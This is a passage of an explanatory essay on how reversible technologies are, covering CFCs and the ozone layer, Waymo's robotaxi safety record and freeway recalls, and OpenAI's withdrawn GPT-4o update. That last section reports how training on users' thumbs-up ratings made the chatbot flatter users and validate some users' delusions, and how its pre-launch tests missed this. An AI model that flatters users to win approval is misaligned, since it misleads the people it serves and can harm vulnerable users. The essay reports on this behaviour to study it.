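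In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. The theory had left out the effect of clouds. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over Antarctica, and the cold produces clouds high in the stratosphere (NOAA, 2026). Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from its harmless compounds. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone quickly, without needing many free oxygen atoms.

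Because of the 1974 work, scientists already had a proposed cause to test when the ozone hole was discovered, instead of a long list of possible ones. The Antarctic measurements then gave governments evidence of actual ozone loss, when before they had only forecasts in which the predicted loss kept getting smaller.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge described the dilemma named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time a technology's harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". CFCs fit this pattern closely. General Motors could have dropped them at almost no cost in 1930, but it had no reason to. By 1974, when there was a reason, large industries depended on them.

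Collingridge proposed ways to deal with his dilemma, but writers on innovation often cite the dilemma and neglect the proposals, according to Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He thought people would always make mistakes, so they should prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find and correct quickly and cheaply. He advised keeping alternatives available and using many small units instead of a few large ones. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because there is less to lose by abandoning them. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

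CFCs would probably have passed a check based only on Collingridge's list of warning signs. A refrigerator is small and cheap, a spray can even more so, and a factory can change its propellant far sooner than a country can replace its power stations. His broader test, which measures how long people take to discover a mistake and correct it, works better. Discovering the mistake with CFCs took 44 years, and the repair will take most of a century. Small units and short lead times make a decision easier to change but do not speed up the atmosphere's recovery.

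Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge for wanting the people affected by a technology to have a say without explaining how to identify them or how to give them influence over more powerful interests. They see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change that need large, urgent ones, though they add that small steps can build up to radical change.

### Parson's ways around the dilemma

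Edward Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, accepts that knowledge and control tend to pull against each other but denies that they always defeat regulators. He describes three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well:

- new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine emitting a known pollutant
- complex systems such as airliners, where precautions are built into the equipment and the routines of a few competent organisations
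- scientific research that might itself cause a catastrophe, where funders can impose a moratorium

Parson argues that societies have done worse with newly discovered ways of causing harm, with risks that depend mainly on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies too loosely defined to regulate as one thing, a group in which he includes artificial intelligence. CFCs are one of his examples of a newly discovered way of causing harm. Regulators knew what CFCs were and roughly how much factories made, but not that they could destroy ozone. Once chemists suggested this, sincere scientific doubt became mixed with the arguments of companies that had something to lose. Parson expects a new mechanism of harm to predict trouble better than a new technology does.

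He proposes that in such cases disciplined speculation be taken seriously before the evidence meets the usual scientific standard. Governments would also have to impose some controls early, accept that these may be too strict, and tighten or loosen them as they learn. He would give technical bodies more authority to adjust the controls, though he admits this raises problems of accountability.

The history of CFCs supports much of this. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, based on the theory. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these gases, on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still gathering the evidence that chlorine had caused the Antarctic hole. The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when they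 agreed that industrial countries would stop almost all production by 1996. These were close to the small, correctable steps Collingridge meant, although governments were taking them to phase out a technology.

Early controls can also restrict something that turns out to be harmless, and Parson's examples of success cannot rule this out. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, the spray-can ban would have cost industry money for no benefit, but the cost would have been modest because other propellants were already on sale.

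### Stopping use, retrieving products and undoing harm

People may call a technology reversible because they can stop further use, retrieve what they have already sold, or undo the harm it has done. Success at one does not imply success at the others. Withdrawing a drug, for example, stops new prescriptions but does not heal the kidneys it has already damaged.

Countries largely succeeded in stopping further use of CFCs. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The main gap is the treaty's exemption for gases that manufacturers use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5% of these gases would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that these emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery.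 Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

A product recall is meant to retrieve what people have already bought. It needs traceable units, a maker who is still in business and accepts responsibility, and owners who respond. Recalls suit cars well, because each car has an identification number and a registered owner to whom the maker can write. Even so, American car recalls typically end with about 60% to 75% of the cars repaired. Most household goods have no register of owners. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission told a workshop in 2017 that recalls had corrected about 65% of the products involved, including stock still in warehouses and shops, but only 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The 6% somewhat understates how well recalls work, because some people throw the product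 away without telling anyone, but it still suggests that a maker should not count on getting much back.

A recall of CFCs could recover only the gas that had not yet escaped. Technicians can pump it out of an old refrigerator if the owner brings the refrigerator in. Gas in foam is harder to recover, and Axios's *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) notes that banned chemicals remain in old building insulation and landfills. Almost forty years after the treaty, the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes support for 127 developing countries to work out how much unwanted gas they hold and plan its collection and disposal. Withdrawing an AI model from a company's own servers is much easier than recalling CFCs, but retrieving an open-weight model that people have downloaded is not.

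Undoing the harm is mostly a matter of waiting. Atmospheric scientists describe how long a gas lasts by its lifetime τ, and if emissions stop, the share remaining after t years is

e^(−t/τ)

The atmospheric lifetime is about 52 years for CFC-11 and about 102 years for CFC-12. Leaks continued after 1987, but even if they had all stopped that year, about 47% of the CFC-11 then in the air and 68% of the CFC-12 would still be there in 2026.

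The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the 2022 scientific assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year. Even full recovery of the ozone layer will not undo the skin cancers that people developed in the meantime.

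One year's measurements don't reliably show whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the difference mainly to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and quotes an estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. The benefit of abandoning a technology may therefore take almost as long to see as the harm did.

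### Why the phase-out worked

Substitutes were probably the most important reason. People wanted cold food and working spray cans, and did not care which gas was used. Cheap hydrocarbons could replace CFCs in many sprays almost at once. For refrigeration, chemists developed hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), whose hydrogen makes most of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. Because chemists knew how CFCs destroyed ozone, they could screen a new gas before anyone sold it. They could not have done this using only the record of decades of safe use in refrigerators.

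The prospect of regulation encouraged the development of substitutes, so their availability doesn't fully explain why governments acted. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for new refrigerants around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market, and the prospect of a treaty created that market. Parson describes a similar pattern in other pollution controls, where arguments about feasibility become easier to win as innovators show that the controls work.

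There were also few producers, and large chemical companies could expect to sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from the early 1990s richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change through a Multilateral Fund. Governments agreed a further $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. Every country eventually joined the treaty. A technology with thousands of producers and no good substitute would be much harder to phase out, even if its harm were equally well understood.

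The replacements, HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are very powerful greenhouse gases, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them back too, and world production and use peaked in 2023. Scientists had known since the 1970s that gases of this general kind trap heat, so the problem was little surprise, but governments put off addressing it while they dealt with ozone.

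Governments could also check compliance without relying on reported figures, because the gases that factories emit can be measured in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. The monitoring network still has large gaps, especially in the global South. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, delegates discussed new stations but could not agree on how to run them.

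## Driverless taxis: a learned system kept within set limits

Waymo can take its whole fleet of driverless taxis off a type of road or send every car new software. Nobody had that kind of control over the CFCs in people's refrigerators. The company began as a Google project in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars rely on deep learning, in which engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing a rule for each situation. No accepted theory gives the limits within which such a network drives safely, and engineers cannot work out from the trained numbers alone how a car will respond to a new arrangement of traffic cones.

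### Where the cars may drive

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to drive itself, including the roads, weather and speeds. The maker chooses this operating envelope in advance, whereas bridge engineers often discovered theirs when a bridge collapsed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains the usual levels of driving automation in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves under all conditions, do not yet exist.

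Waymo has widened this domain in steps. It first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. IIHS dates the San Francisco service to 2022, the Los Angeles service to 2023 and a limited start in Austin to 2024. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), each expansion starts with closed-course trials and continues with phased testing on public roads. Passengers in California could not take freeway trips until November 2025, after years of freeway testing. Waymo also introduces new vehicles gradually. In October 2026 it announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would start in three cities before going to others (Waymo, 2026).

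The cars are similar enough that experience with one is evidence about the rest, and their sensors record each crash in detail. Federal rules require Waymo to report any crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury, whereas human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. The record also comes from ordinary passenger service, so it could not be distorted by the cars behaving differently in tests.

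### The record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares how often they crashed with how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Crashes involving | Waymo cars | Human drivers, expected | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
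| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

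The comparison counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 combined miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. Counting their collision once, while counting every crash of a Waymo car, would make the human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

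Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. That national estimate may be wrong for particular cities, but without the adjustment the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury, so newer vehicles do not explain the gap. There is no good local crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive.

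### What independent researchers found

IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

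The 68% depends partly on those judgements, since the researchers classed only 22% of 736 crashes as likely to be reported. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. If human drivers there report fewer minor crashes, their recorded crash rate would be too low. Waymo's own analysis, which covers only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

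About half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data are rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In most of the remaining rear-end crashes, therefore, another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo car.

Outside researchers still depend on Waymo for its mileage figures. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a rival, but could not calculate a crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

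### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), had calculated how many it would need. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, its chance of completing n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)^n. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives

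n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo says its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it could cover the same distance in about 16 months. The fleet's total must have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026.

That total does not show that Waymo's cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. The calculation holds only if nobody dies in any crash involving the fleet, whoever is at fault. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The 1.09 figure is also an average over all American roads and vehicles, including rural highways and motorcycles, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

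Even a fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human one would have a 45% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that a study would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of only 20%. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can judge injury rates sooner. The same calculation for the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles gives only 3.9 million injury-free miles, about a week of Waymo's driving. The three serious crashes, against 58 expected, are the best available evidence about deaths, because serious injuries and deaths often come from the same kinds of crash. But a fault that rarely causes a crash, and usually kills someone when it does, could be absent from all these figures.

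### How many of those miles count

Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software, a problem that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles.

Waymo combines results from different versions because dividing the miles among them would make each comparison less certain. It also argues that recent driving dominates the total. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through March, so about 50 million of the 271 million came from the following three months. Studies of automatic emergency braking similarly combine several manufacturers' systems. Combining results works well for estimating how many crashes a technology has prevented so far, but less well for predicting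 what its next version will do.

Suppose Waymo ran one version for four weeks, or about 16 million miles, and then replaced it. At the rates in its analysis, its cars would have about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have about 60. That would be enough to show this version caused fewer injuries. But four weeks without a death would show only that its death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. If miles driven by earlier versions didn't count, Waymo could never drive enough to finish the test for deaths before the next update.

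Waymo's argument about deaths therefore rests on the same kind of design stability that Downer describes in airliners, and on testing each new version against set criteria before release. In one study, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but human drivers had caused all of the crashes, so the study could not show whether the software makes fatal mistakes of its own.

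Waymo's safety record also reflects the work of people. A car in a confusing situation can request information from a remote employee, and Reimer describes the service as having "a lot of human components behind the scenes". If Waymo expanded faster than it could train those employees, its past record would be a weaker guide to future safety, even if the software stayed the same.

### The freeway closures

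Waymo's safety analysis covers city streets because the company has driven few miles on freeways, which were a new part of its operational design domain. On 18 May 2026, only months after Waymo opened freeways to passengers, its cars drove into active construction zones in California. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 such entries, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some cars had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo changed the software and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

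The change did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesperson told KQED that the ban would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the fault (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

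Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, although the order applied only in California. The affected areas were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City rides continued, at more than half a million a week.

The closures expose a weakness in relying on an operational design domain. A company can keep cars off freeways by removing freeways from their permitted routes. But a permitted freeway can close overnight, and the car itself then has to recognise the closure, so the limit is only as reliable as the learned system it is supposed to constrain.

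This warning could not have come from crash statistics, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries. The lack of injuries is weak reassurance, since eleven entries without one, the number behind Waymo's November recall, are compatible with a risk of nearly one in four that the next entry injures someone. The entries were also not independent, because cars with the same software are likely to misread the same closure. The department acted before any worker had been hurt, much as engineers on cable-stayed bridges fitted dampers before a cable failed.

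### Recall by software update

Waymo filed two recalls in November. One covered 4,488 cars that might enter closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported on 28 November that this recall had no final fix. The other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Waymo had already sent out an update for that fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

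Many car owners never bring their cars in to have a faulty part replaced. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it can update every car. It can also restrict the cars while engineers look for a fix, as it did when it kept them off freeways.

However, a new part is usually easier to check. Replacing a cracked brake hose doesn't change a car's steering or engine, and the manufacturer can test the new hose separately. Changing a neural network to recognise one kind of closure may alter how it responds to other things on the road, so Waymo has to test much more than the fix itself. A mistake in the update would also reach the whole fleet. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that every car recalled in June had the same fault.

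Waymo had to keep its driverless cars off freeways until it had a software version that could recognise lane closures reliably. Going back to the previous version can sometimes undo a bad update, but it would not have helped Waymo in November, because its cars had been driving into closed freeway lanes since at least May.

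## A chatbot update withdrawn: GPT-4o and the recall of AI models

Going back to an earlier version helped OpenAI in April 2025, though it would not have helped Waymo in November 2026. An update had made GPT-4o, then the default model in the chatbot ChatGPT, flatter its users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

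### How the update passed its tests

To update a model, OpenAI trains it further, first on examples of good answers. The model then produces its own answers, which OpenAI scores using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

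The April update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

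honest: 1.0(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering answer ranks above the honest one once w is above one third. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, the honest answer still ranks higher after either change alone, but the flattering one ranks higher after both. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI also tested the combined update, which generally did well on its standard sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they do not deserve it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported flattery.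 OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and the training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. A larger trial would have had the same flaw, and would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

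OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from usage data and complaints that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about five days.

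OpenAI caught another fault with less help from users. In June 2025 it withdrew a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content that violated, or might violate, OpenAI's rules (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*). The monitoring software already counted such content, but OpenAI had not been routinely counting flattery.

### Harm that takes longer to appear

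Flattery is visible in a single conversation, but five days is too short to find out whether an update makes people dependent on a chatbot or worsens delusions. Researchers have since looked for these slower harms, but most of their studies don't distinguish between model versions.

The best causal evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the fourth used no chatbot. People with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They were also relatively more inclined to take their problems to the AI instead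 of friends and family, though they spent no less time with other people.

These effects are small, but they might be larger in ordinary use, because the trial lasted only three weeks and its chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. This supports the suspicion that OpenAI's A/B test measured the wrong thing.

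A trial of whether chatbots cause delusions would be unethical, so researchers rely on case reports and medical records. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described a suicide. People volunteered these reports, and nobody verified them. The clinicians, working in pairs, initially agreed only 71% of the time on whether a report described delusions.

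In most of the 86 reports that give a date, the reported harm began between April and September 2025. The April update is unlikely to explain most of them, because it was withdrawn within days. ChatGPT also gained memory across conversations in April, and its number of users was growing. The support group began collecting reports in August 2025, which probably favoured recent cases.

According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38, or about 1 in 1,400, whose chatbot use appeared to have made their condition worse, mainly by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because a record mentions chatbot use only if the patient brings it up or a doctor asks.

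OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 500 million users, 0.07% would be 350,000 people. This estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since some people in any large population have psychosis or mania.

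*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence cannot establish a cause. Still, the Danish records and the support group's reports describe a similar pattern, and chatbots probably worsen some people's existing delusions. Nobody knows how often this happens or how often chatbots trigger a first episode.

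*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines how false beliefs pass between user and chatbot, and concludes that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies sustained delusional content more than flattery did. If so, restoring an older version would not fully repair a conversation that had already gone wrong, because the earlier replies would still be part of the model's input and it would tend to continue in the same direction.

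### Two attempts to retire GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the older model for paying customers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the protesters cared but not how many users agreed.

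*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That seems too dismissive, because one person in Lai's sample had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. This was a practical loss, whatever the person felt about the model.

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o a second time. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may have been several times higher, since ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by then. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*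 (2026).

This time OpenAI did not give way. It removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users on 13 February, and for the last business customers after 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the model had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, including 451 as the default. The protest therefore delayed its retirement by about 190 days.

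This is a mild case of the Collingridge dilemma. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from its menu at any time, but people had built habits, work and relationships around it, so removing it had become disruptive. VentureBeat reports an argument that the movement was itself evidence of a problem, because GPT-4o had catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval. But a protest does not by itself show that a product has harmed people, since they also campaign to save television programmes and local pubs.

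OpenAI attributed the retirement to low use and improvements in newer models, so by its account this was also not a safety recall. The retirement does not show how users would respond if OpenAI had to remove a popular model quickly because of a danger the users could not see.

### Which version has the safety record?

"GPT-4o" was the name of a series of models. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the rollback. Strictly, a model version is one fixed set of weights, but ChatGPT's behaviour also depends on the software around them. The table gives examples of changes from OpenAI's release notes.

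| What changed | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | In October 2025 GPT-5 Instant received further training to recognise distress |
| Instructions | In January 2026 a new system prompt made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
| Settings | In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 could think in its Extended mode, and corrected this on 4 February |
| Tools | In May 2026 two GPT-5.5 models lost canvas, a workspace for writing and code |
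| Safeguards | By October 2025 a router was sending sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen |

OpenAI releases new versions often. The website endoflife.date, which tracks how long companies support their software, lists ten numbered releases from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, or about one every seven weeks. That count excludes the smaller changes in the table.

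Seven weeks is long enough to reveal common, obvious failures, because so many people use each version, but it is far too short to reveal slow harms. In the reports Morrin and colleagues studied that gave a length of use, people had typically used a chatbot for 12 months. At the recent pace, OpenAI would release about seven numbered versions in that time, and a doctor could not tell which of them had contributed to an illness. The herbs sold as Fang Ji posed the same problem.

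Even two versions of a model with the same name can behave very differently. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version met the company's standards 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. OpenAI had also used those standards to train the model, so the score may exaggerate the improvement. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found a smaller change, a 39% drop in undesirable responses. But if an update can improve a model this much without changing its name, another could make it much worse.

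Evidence from an old version is therefore most useful for deciding what to check again in the new one. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through both models before switching. This reveals differences only in the kinds of request a developer thinks to include. Developers can also choose a dated version, whose weights stay fixed until OpenAI shuts it down.

OpenAI will shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less. Wu found that OpenAI had never released a dated copy of the later GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT. Outside researchers who suspect that version caused a particular harm therefore cannot simply run it again.

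### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have already had to decide when updated software needs a new review. The FDA normally requires one before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will develop and test them, and what risks the changes bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

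For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many known strokes as the old one, with no more false alarms.

This works best for a device with one job and a clear measure of failure. People use ChatGPT for everything from programming to advice about a divorce, and no list of tests covers all of that. Such a plan controls only the changes and failures that the company foresees. If OpenAI had needed one in April 2025, it could have described the new reward signal, passed every test and still released the flattering model, because it had not thought to include a test for flattery.

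The European Union defines a model much more broadly. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat later training by the same company as part of one model's life cycle. This stops a company from escaping its duties by renaming an update, but it would be a mistake to treat the whole life cycle as one unit when counting safe uses.

### What a company can take back

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal is any measure meant to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is one meant to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it.

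OpenAI can do either with a hosted model, one that runs on computers it controls. The April rollback reached every user in about a day, whereas recalls of household goods usually correct only a small share of the items already sold. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who tried to build their own GPT-4o by using the original to train a copy. OpenAI cannot switch off such a copy, though it may be a poor imitation.

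An open-weight model is much harder to recall. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. If it found a dangerous fault in them, it could stop offering the files, warn people and publish a corrected version, but it could not delete copies already downloaded, and anyone with a copy could make more. The AI Act defines a recall by what it aims to achieve, so a company could announce one and still leave most copies in use.

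One advantage of downloaded weights for safety research is that they stay the same unless their owner changes them, so researchers can test exactly the same version years later. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that in October 2026 a #keep4o supporter proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. That would help anyone studying harms that develop slowly, but it would also permanently release a model that clinicians judged worse than its successor in difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence. Supervised access for researchers would provide much of the benefit with less of the risk.

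Recalling a model does not undo what people have already done on its advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the April update could urge users to act impulsively, and restoring the old version did not help those who already had. In Morrin and colleagues' study, a third of the reports described a relationship breaking down, and 17% described someone losing a job. Similarly, if an AI agent sends a payment or deletes a file, withdrawing the model does not reverse the action.

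### Who has to report harm

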